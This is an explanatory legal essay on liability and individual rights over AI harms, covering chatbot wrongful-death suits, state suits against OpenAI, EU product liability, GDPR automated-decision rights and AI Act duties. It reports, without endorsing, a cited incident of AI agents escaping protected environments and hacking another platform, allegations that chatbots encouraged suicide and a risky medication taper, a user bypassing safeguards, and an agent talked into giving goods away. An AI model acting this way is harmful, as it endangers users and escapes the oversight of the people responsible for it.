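Courts traditionally regarded suicide as an independent act that broke the chain of causation between the defendant's conduct and the death. California has recognised exceptions since 1960. A negligent defendant can be liable there if its conduct produced a mental condition in which the victim could not resist the impulse. This helps to explain why plaintiffs in the chatbot cases emphasise delusion and dependence.

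*Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, is likely to test this point. Their 16-year-old son Adam had killed himself that spring, and they allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and became his "suicide coach". OpenAI replied in November 2025 that it did not cause his death. It said that he had shown earlier signs of suicidal thinking, that he had broken its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Those repeated prompts could be evidence that the safeguards worked, or that the system repeatedly detected an emergency and still continued the conversation.

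These families have better evidence than most accident victims because chat logs record exactly what the product did, though the logs can't show what would have happened without it. California courts usually ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, so the Raines do not have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found a driver two thirds responsible for a fatal crash and Tesla one third responsible. The driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and looked away from the road. His car killed a young woman and badly injured her boyfriend. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. Manufacturers are expected to allow for careless users, so the driver's mistake did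 not excuse the design. The chatbot cases are harder to win because suicide and murder are deliberate acts.

### Where the chatbot cases stand

| Case | Court | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Federal court, Florida | Settled in January 2026, after most claims had survived a motion to dismiss |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* and related cases | San Francisco Superior Court | Judge coordinated them in early 2026; no verdict |
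| *Lyons v. OpenAI* (murder-suicide) | Federal court, California | Judge refused in April 2026 to halt the case |
| *Doe v. OpenAI* (stalking) | San Francisco Superior Court | Interim order in April 2026 keeps the ex-boyfriend's account blocked |
| Florida State University shooting | Federal court, Florida | Both sides argued in autumn 2026 over whether to dismiss |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | Federal court, California | Judge ordered the release of chat logs on 3 December 2026 |

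Garcia's case settled before trial. A filing of 7 January 2026 shows that the agreement included Character.AI, its two founders and Google, as Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Garcia had alleged that Google gave the start-up substantial help while knowing the dangers, and Conway had refused to dismiss Google from the case. The defendants also settled four other cases. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) adds that the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case. Because the case settled, no court found the defendants liable and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, which does not bind other judges.

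The largest group of cases is in San Francisco. Early in 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate the suits against OpenAI so that one judge can handle the evidence and legal issues they share. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 suits, and the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13. Murphy paused the cases until a trial judge took over. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, from late 2026, describes families who were still finding out whether the company can be held legally responsible.

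In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits that it expected to join the group. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness, whose family alleges that ChatGPT persuaded him over three months of philosophical conversation that life was suffering. The other two plaintiffs survived what they call AI-induced psychosis. The parents of a woman with epilepsy also sued that month over a schedule that ChatGPT allegedly drew up for reducing her anti-seizure medicine, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Causation may be simpler to prove in that case, because a neurologist can testify about what happens when such a patient stops taking the drug.

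Two of the rulings in the table show what a lawsuit can achieve before anyone proves liability. In the stalking case, a judge ordered OpenAI within days to hand over the ex-boyfriend's chat logs and keep his account blocked (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). Such orders help a woman who fears an attack more than damages afterwards would.

OpenAI wanted the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations to stay sealed, but Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found no compelling reason for this (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). She set the release for 8 December and withheld the passages about weapons and explosives. She did not decide whether OpenAI was negligent.

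### States as plaintiffs

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued OpenAI in June. Earlier in the year, Kentucky had sued Character Technologies in what Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* calls the first state action against an AI chatbot.

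The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that OpenAI deceived parents and the public by telling them ChatGPT was safe when it was not. The states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

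A deception claim avoids much of what makes the family cases difficult. Under a typical state consumer protection law, an attorney general seeking penalties has to show that the company made misleading claims, but not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. So it matters less whether software is a product or whether a user's own act broke the chain of causation. The First Amendment is also less of an obstacle, because it does not protect false advertising. But the state must find a statement specific enough to be false. A promise that an app suits children over 12 is easier to test than a general claim to be trustworthy.

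The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change ChatGPT. Some also want limits on developing self-improving AI models unless the company can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A judge who finds that a company misled its customers would normally order it to stop misleading them. Restricting a line of research would go much further, and the states will have to explain how it would remedy the deception.

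OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company had introduced parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users. No court has ruled on the eight suits' allegations. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta had just agreed to pay $18 billion to settle states' claims over children's safety.

### The European Union's new product rules

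European Union member states must apply Directive 2024/2853, which replaces the 1985 product liability directive, from 9 December 2026. Like its predecessor, it imposes strict liability, so the injured person must prove only a defect, damage and a causal link.

The new directive expressly makes software a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. This settles much of what American courts are still arguing about, but information is still not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. European judges will have to decide whether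 dangerous advice from a chatbot is more like the column or a software fault.

To see how the rules on evidence work, suppose an AI-controlled insulin pump gives a patient far too much insulin. She knows what happened to her, but only the manufacturer can see how the software chose the dose.

1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as her hospital records. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets.
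2. The court presumes that the pump was defective if the manufacturer does not disclose that evidence. It also does so if the pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use.
3. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of that defect.
4. If the case is so complex that she still faces excessive difficulty, she needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes whichever she could not otherwise prove.

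The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. It also stays responsible for defects caused by updates under its control or by its failure to supply a necessary security update. It may escape liability if scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence. The defence could matter a great deal for AI, since developers often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does. But it fails if anyone could have discovered the defect, and ordinary testing can reveal a dangerous tendency even when nobody can explain it.

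The directive covers only products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A substantially modified product counts as new, so a major update could bring an older chatbot under the new rules. The directive takes effect through national statutes. If a state has not passed one in time, an injured person cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

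Compensation is available for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or private data. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not qualify for compensation on their own.

The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue over some of these other harms. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims that depend on fault under national law. A rejected job applicant, for example, might claim that a company's careless use of hiring software led to discrimination. She would still have had to prove that the company broke a duty of care. But if the breach had probably influenced the software's output, the court could have presumed that it did. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems.

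The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, because it saw no prospect of agreement among the EU's lawmakers. Critics thought that the AI Act and the new product rules made the proposal unnecessary. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for it, objected that withdrawal would leave legal uncertainty. The critics were right about the insulin pump but wrong about the job applicant, who gets no help from the product directive and must prove her case under whatever national rules apply.

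### Injuries that do not lead to lawsuits

Chatbot lawsuits mostly concern the worst injuries. The psychiatrists Frances and Pierre (2026) describe ten known suits against OpenAI and Character Technologies by the end of 2025, and seven of the users had died by suicide. Someone with a less serious harm, such as a delusion lasting a few months or a loss from bad tax advice, would probably spend more on a lawyer than a court would award.

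Class actions can combine small losses. In September 2026 two ChatGPT users proposed one, alleging that human reviewers at outside companies read millions of private conversations without the users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. But people suing for damages in federal court must show a concrete harm. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled on a case involving 8,185 people whom a credit agency had wrongly flagged as possible terrorists or criminals. Only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could sue over the false label, because the others had only a false alert in a file. A company's terms of use may also require customers to bring their claims individually before a private arbitrator.

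Suing over a danger that has not yet hurt the plaintiff is even harder. In November 2026 four non-profit groups asked a San Francisco court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, but not for damages. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites an incident in July 2026 when hundreds of AI agents escaped OpenAI's protected environments and hacked another company's platform. California's Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property themselves, but the state's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to fight the practice it objects to. The groups may therefore be allowed to sue, but they still have to prove that the companies' conduct was unlawful or unfair.

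Some victims of serious harm cannot prove their case. Suppose that, among 100 million users, 10,000 would die by suicide in a given period without chatbots, and that chatbots raise the number to 11,000, causing 1,000 more deaths. If nothing else distinguishes the cases, the chance that a chatbot caused any particular death is 1,000 in 11,000, or about 9 percent. A civil claimant normally has to show that her account is more likely than not to be true, so all 11,000 families would lose if they sued.

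Chat logs may help the families with the most striking conversations prove causation, but courts have no good solution for the rest. In 1980, California's Supreme Court relaxed the rules on causation for women whose mothers had taken a harmful pregnancy drug decades earlier. The women could not tell which company had made the pills, so the court let them recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. However, they had evidence that the drug had caused their cancers. Dividing liability among companies would not help a family that cannot tell whether a chatbot made any difference.

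## Individual rights against automated decisions

People who could never prove an injury in court may still have rights over an automated decision. Suppose Lena, who lives in Frankfurt, applies online for an €8,000 car loan. A credit agency calculates her score, the bank's software compares it with a minimum, and she is refused within seconds. She has no injury to sue over and may not know that software made the decision. EU law lets her demand an explanation and a human review. American law would give her the reasons for the refusal sooner, but usually no right to a human review.

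### When a score is a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must also let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

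The right's weak point is that it applies only when software decides alone. A credit agency can argue that it only supplies a score and that the bank decides. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, took this position against a woman whom a lender had turned down. It told her her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. The data protection authority in Hesse took no further action, so she went to court.

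The EU Court of Justice ruled on her case, C-634/21, in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise nobody would owe her an explanation, since the agency would not be making the decision and the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person never objects.

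How strongly a lender relies on a score is a question of fact. The German court found that a poor score almost always leads to refusal. A bank that also weighs an applicant's salary and savings has a better argument that the score did not determine the outcome.

Article 22 can still apply when a company adds an employee to the process. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a dispute over driver accounts that Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

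### What an explanation must contain

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person who is subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the credit agency must describe, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a complicated formula is not.

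Suppose the bank's minimum score is 60 and Lena scored 55. The agency tells her that an unpaid phone bill lowered her score by eight points, so she would have scored 63 without it. If the bill belongs to somebody else with the same name, she now knows what to correct. She would have learned less from the full formula, unless she knew statistics.

Agencies often reply that their methods are trade secrets, which the Court did not accept as an automatic excuse. An agency that makes this claim must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

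Lena can therefore proceed as follows:

1. She asks the agency and the bank for her data and an explanation. They normally have one month to answer.
2. She asks the agency to correct the phone bill, because the GDPR gives her a right to have inaccurate personal data put right.
3. She asks the bank for a human review. A newer law helps her here, the Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026. It gives borrowers a right to an explanation and a review whenever a credit assessment *involves* automated processing, so she need not prove that software decided alone.
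4. If either company refuses, she can complain to her data protection authority free of charge or go to court. The authority can order disclosure and impose fines.

None of this entitles her to the loan. The bank can correct the bill, reconsider her application and still refuse, as long as the refusal is lawful.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 into a list of situations in which fully automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also have let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even when a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal abandoned a prohibition that had only limited exceptions.

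The member states apparently had doubts too. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that their compromise text in the Council had dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Commission had proposed changes to the AI Act in the same package, but according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), lawmakers separated them because some of the Act's deadlines were only months away. The AI Act changes passed in 2026 and did not alter Article 22. Unless the Commission's version returns in the final negotiations, the wording that the Court interpreted will remain.

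### What the AI Act adds for individuals

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, so nobody has to request anything. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices. The original eight, in force since February 2025, are:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting that an individual will commit a crime (the ban covers predictions based only on profiling or personality)
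- scraping faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
- recognising emotions at work or in schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race or religion
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with narrow exceptions

Lawmakers added the ninth in 2026, and it takes effect this December. It covers AI systems, such as "nudification" apps, that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

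The ban on social scoring doesn't help Lena, because an ordinary credit score based on her payment history is legal. The ban could apply if the bank marked her down for behaviour that had nothing to do with repaying loans.

Under Article 50, chatbots have had to tell users that they are talking to AI, and deepfakes have had to carry labels, since 2 August 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). If the bank's chatbot takes Lena's application, she should learn that it is a chatbot. The bank's duty to tell her that an algorithm scored her comes from Article 26, not Article 50. Article 26 requires deployers to inform people when they use high-risk systems on them (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, 2025), and credit scoring is on the high-risk list.

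Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most kinds of high-risk system and applies when the decision significantly affects the person and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She requests the explanation from the deployer, in this case the bank.

Unlike Article 22, Article 86 applies even when a human makes the final decision, but only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Borrowers now have that right under the Consumer Credit Directive, so Article 86 will matter more to job applicants rejected after software ranked them. They probably cannot rely on it before December 2027, because lawmakers have postponed the rules for many high-risk systems until then and Article 86 depends on the same classification.

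### The same refusal in Denver

If Lena lived in Denver, her main rights would come from two federal laws of the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the bank must notify her of its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application, and either give her the specific reasons or tell her she can ask for them. The rules expressly reject "you did not reach the qualifying score" as a reason. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the bank to name the credit bureau and disclose the score it used. Lena can then get a free copy of her file and dispute the phone bill, which the bureau normally has to investigate within 30 days. She can sue over violations of either law, but neither gives her a right to human review of the decision.

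Colorado is about to add such a right through its General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026). The bill replaces the state's 2024 AI law, which never took effect. From 1 January 2027, it applies to decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and education if an automated system's output materially influences them. This scope is broader than Article 22's because the software need not make the decision alone.

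A company must tell people beforehand that it uses such a system. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the system's role in plain language and explain how to find out more, including the system's name and the sources of the data. A bank can do this in its federal credit notice. The person can correct wrong data, but not a score or a prediction, and can ask for a review by someone trained who has the power to overrule the system and does not simply accept its output. The company has to provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which gives it an easy excuse to refuse.

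Colorado's legislature dropped the 2024 AI law's duty of care, risk management programmes, impact assessments and company reports to the attorney general, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC. The amended law depends much more on individuals asking questions.

Those individuals cannot sue under the new law, although they keep their rights under older discrimination and consumer laws. Only the attorney general can enforce it. If he thinks a company can fix the problem, he must usually give it 60 days to do so first. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for this work in the first year, assuming it would take 0.4 of an extra employee.

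Enforcement will probably start late as well. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the 2024 law in April 2026, and the federal Justice Department moved to join the case. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that the attorney general agreed not to enforce the law, or any replacement, until the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has 28 days after the state completes its rules to request one, so the request may not come until late January. EPIC thinks the new law may have removed the basis for some or all of xAI's claims, because many of the provisions xAI challenged are gone.

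Even after that, the attorney general plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the attorney general had not defined this phrase and could change his mind. California's own rules on automated decisions begin on the same day, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that many systems may fall outside them.

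### Proving a pattern

Everything Lena has learned so far concerns her own file. It will not tell her whether the bank's software turns down women more often than men. In American law, she would need a claim of disparate impact, which means that a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The claimant does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. (EU law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination.)

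Courts have developed the idea furthest in hiring. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and screening software passes 300 of the men and 180 of the women, the women's pass rate is 60 percent of the men's. Federal agencies have traditionally treated anything below 80 percent as a warning sign. The employer must then show that the software selects for something the job requires. Even if it does, the women can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful method that would have excluded fewer of them.

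If women had passed at the men's rate, 120 more would have got through, but nobody can say which 120. Individual explanations would not reveal the problem, because each rejected woman might be told, correctly, that she had a gap in her employment history. A disparate impact claim starts instead from the difference between men's and women's pass rates.

*Mobley v. Workday* is the main test of this idea for AI. Workday sells software that many large employers use for job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued in 2023, saying that employers using the software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions, much as SCHUFA had said of the banks. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated screening to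 it.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to pursue their age claims together because, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*, she saw one alleged policy, the use of Workday's recommendation system, and one central question, its effect on older applicants. In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no disparate impact claim (HR Dive, 2026). (Age claims are easier for employers to defend, because they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.) In June she allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people by using signs of illness such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday denies the allegations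 and says its tools look only at qualifications.

Lin has not decided whether the software discriminates, and the case may yet break up into individual claims. More than 15,000 people have joined the group claiming age discrimination. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to dissolve the group, arguing that for the overwhelming majority of members there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored them. In its filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that applicants reported the same rejections and unanswered applications from 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained from the company does not include it. Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027.

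Workday's objection is a good argument for notices like Colorado's. Applicants cannot easily prove that software screened them if nobody had to tell them at the time. Claims Journal mentions this as one likely reason there have been so few lawsuits over hiring software.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination laws, backed Mobley earlier in the case. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Applicants can still sue, but they have to pay for their own statisticians.

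### Are the rights worth having?

Critics of individual rights think these rights leave the work of challenging a decision to the person least able to do it. *Slave to the Algorithm?* (Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, 2017) warned of a "transparency fallacy", because most people lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation. The two European cases support the critics. The woman in the SCHUFA case waited about five years for the Court's answer. The Austrian customer, whose dispute was over a €10 phone contract, won in a national court in 2019 but was still trying to get a proper explanation in 2025.

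There is no EU-wide count of requests under Article 22. In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey of about 27,000 people, roughly four in ten had heard of a right to have a say in automated decisions, and fewer than one in ten said they had used it. Actual use is probably lower, since some respondents may have been thinking of an ordinary complaint to a company.

Since 2023, New York City has required employers to audit certain hiring software for bias and tell applicants about it. In 2025, the state comptroller found that the responsible city agency had received two complaints in two years. The city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The low number of complaints was therefore not evidence that employers were obeying the law.

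Rights to correct data have a better record, at least when people get help. In a 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission, about a quarter of 1,001 participants found potentially important errors in their credit reports. Roughly four fifths of those who filed a dispute had their reports changed. But the researchers had helped participants read their reports, which Lena would have to do alone.

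Defenders reply that one person's complaint can expose a practice that affects thousands. In Finland, a man complained after a lender refused him credit for an online purchase. The case revealed that the lender's scoring system gave points for sex and first language, and that he would have received the credit had he been a woman or a Swedish speaker. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal prohibited the lender from using the method and threatened it with a €100,000 fine.

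People can also pool the records they obtain. In the same year, two German non-profits asked the public to request their SCHUFA records and donate copies, and about 2,800 people did. Journalists who analysed the records found people whom SCHUFA rated as risky although their files contained nothing negative. Because the donors were volunteers, the journalists could not tell how common such ratings were, but they would have had no records to analyse without the right of access.

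The other defence is that a right to challenge automated decisions respects people's dignity, whatever the result. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban give this as one reason for such a right in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). On this view, Lena is owed an answer from somebody who can change the decision, even if the refusal turns out to be correct. This is persuasive for a loan or a job, where the decision can shape years of someone's life. The quality of the review also matters, because an employee who confirms every refusal in 30 seconds has not listened to her, and she will seldom be able to tell.

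## Socio-technical law: duties on design, testing and human oversight

A rejected applicant may be able to demand a human review, but she can't ensure that it is done well. That depends on the reviewer's training and workload, what the software displays, and whether the employer lets staff overrule it in practice. Socio-technical law puts duties on the companies that control these conditions, whether or not anyone complains.

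### Why testing the model is not enough

Harm can come from a model in combination with its users, its data and the institution around it, so testing the model alone can miss it. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to machine learning and criticised a habit among computer scientists of treating fairness as a property of a model's inputs and outputs.

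Their main example was software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Engineers can adjust the scores until they meet some statistical definition of fairness. But a judge decides who goes to jail, and if judges follow high scores for some defendants and ignore them for others, fair scores will produce unfair sentences. Selbst and colleagues called this mistake the "framing trap", because the engineers have left the judge out of the frame. They described four more traps, which also occur in hiring:

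- The portability trap is moving a system to a setting where it works badly. A program that learned to rank software engineers may be useless for ranking nurses.
- The formalism trap is reducing a contested idea such as fairness to a formula. Applicants may also care whether anyone listened to them, which an error rate does not measure.
- The ripple effect trap is overlooking how people change their behaviour once the system arrives. Applicants may start writing CVs for the software, and recruiters may stop reading them.
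- The solutionism trap is assuming that the best answer involves technology at all.

AI agents illustrate the portability problem. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a vending machine business that Anthropic gave its model Claude to run. After a poor start and some improvements, the agent did much better in Anthropic's own offices. When the same system moved to the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A test in Anthropic's offices could not have shown what journalists would persuade the agent to do.

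Lawmakers have difficulty deciding how much to require, because nobody can test a product on every possible user in every possible workplace. They therefore have to choose a few duties and specify who must carry them out. The EU AI Act does this most fully for the systems it classifies as high-risk.

### One hiring program under the AI Act

Suppose a company in Lyon sells a program that reads CVs and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. A public hospital and a supermarket chain buy it. Under the Act, the company is the provider and the two employers are deployers. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, set 2 December 2027 as the date from which their main duties will apply.

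The provider first has to work out whether the program is high-risk. An annex to the Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, and the European Commission's *Employment* page gives a tool that matches and ranks candidates as an example. Systems that pose no significant risk are exempt, such as one that only converts CVs into a common format. This exception never covers a system that profiles people, and scoring applicants is profiling. Leaving the final choice to a recruiter does not by itself exempt a program either. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a program may be high-risk if it heavily influences which candidates advance. A provider that claims the exception must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

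The provider must then manage the system's risks for as long as the system is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them under normal use and foreseeable misuse, and takes measures against them. It might discover that the program marks down gaps in employment, which disadvantages women who took parental leave. The provider should first try to change the design, perhaps by leaving gaps out of the score. If some of the effect remains, it adds other controls and tells the employers. Before selling the program, the provider must also test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance.

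Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. It therefore probably doesn't cover the danger that most employers in a city will buy the same program and reject the same people.

The data duties address a problem close to Selbst's portability trap. According to CMS's *EU AI Act questions and answers*, the data used for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The provider must also consider the setting in which customers will use the program, so CVs from Parisian banks would be poor data for a program that ranks nurses in Marseille.

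To check for ethnic bias, the provider needs to know applicants' ethnicity, but data protection law generally forbids companies to process such information. The Act lets providers use it when nothing else will reveal the bias, as long as they keep it secure, do not pass it on and delete it afterwards. In 2026 lawmakers extended this permission to deployers, so the hospital may now check its own shortlists for bias, though it does not have to.

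The provider then writes a technical file on the program's design, data and tests, and keeps it for ten years. Small companies can fill in a simplified form for this file. The program must record its operation automatically, and the provider must give employers instructions that describe the program's accuracy and limits.

Human oversight is partly a design duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable the recruiter to understand the program's limits, interpret its scores, overrule them and stop the system. The provider must also help recruiters stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends. Employers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

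Before hiring software is sold, the provider itself must confirm that these requirements have been met, as the European Commission's *Article 43* page explains. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider checks its quality management system, compares the technical file with the Act's requirements, and verifies that it designed and will monitor the program as the file describes. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark, and registers the program. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification.

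Both employers must tell their workers' representatives about the program before using it (Taylor Wessing, *Obligations on deployers*). But only the hospital has to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. That duty falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some others such as banks and insurers (European Commission, *Recital 96*). The hospital must describe how it will use the program, how often and on whom. It must also identify the likely harms, say who will oversee the program, and plan what to do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national agency that polices products.

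Of these duties, the hospital's assessment is closest to what Selbst and colleagues had in mind, because it concerns a particular institution using a program on particular people. Most private employers, including the supermarket, are exempt from it. The supermarket will probably need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, which covers some of the same ground, and the hospital can reuse parts of its own data protection assessment. But the supermarket's use of the same program on job applicants still gets less scrutiny.

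Once the program is in use, the provider must collect evidence of how it performs, and employers must report problems. A breach of fundamental rights law, such as unlawful discrimination, counts as a serious incident. The provider normally has to report one within 15 days of learning of it. Authorities can demand documents, order a correction or take the program off the market, and fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. (For smaller companies it is whichever is lower.)

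### Late standards and new deadlines

An engineer who reads that data must be "sufficiently representative" still does not know how many CVs to collect. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply such details. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and companies need not follow them. A provider that follows them gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators must treat it as meeting the requirements the standards cover unless they can show otherwise.

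*AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, describes the delays to the standards. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one of August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

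This is partly because the Commission made its request about a year before lawmakers adopted the Act, so the drafters were writing specifications for a text that kept changing. Standards committees also work by consensus among national delegations, which is slow on any subject. This subject is unusual for them, and it is much harder to agree on how much a hiring program may disadvantage women than on how much weight a ladder should hold.

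Lawmakers responded by postponing the duties. Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. Their presidents signed it on 8 July, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July as Regulation 2026/1744. The high-risk duties for hiring, credit scoring and the other listed uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, they moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted the duties to start once standards were available, with these dates as the latest possible start. The regulation fixes the dates instead, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again.

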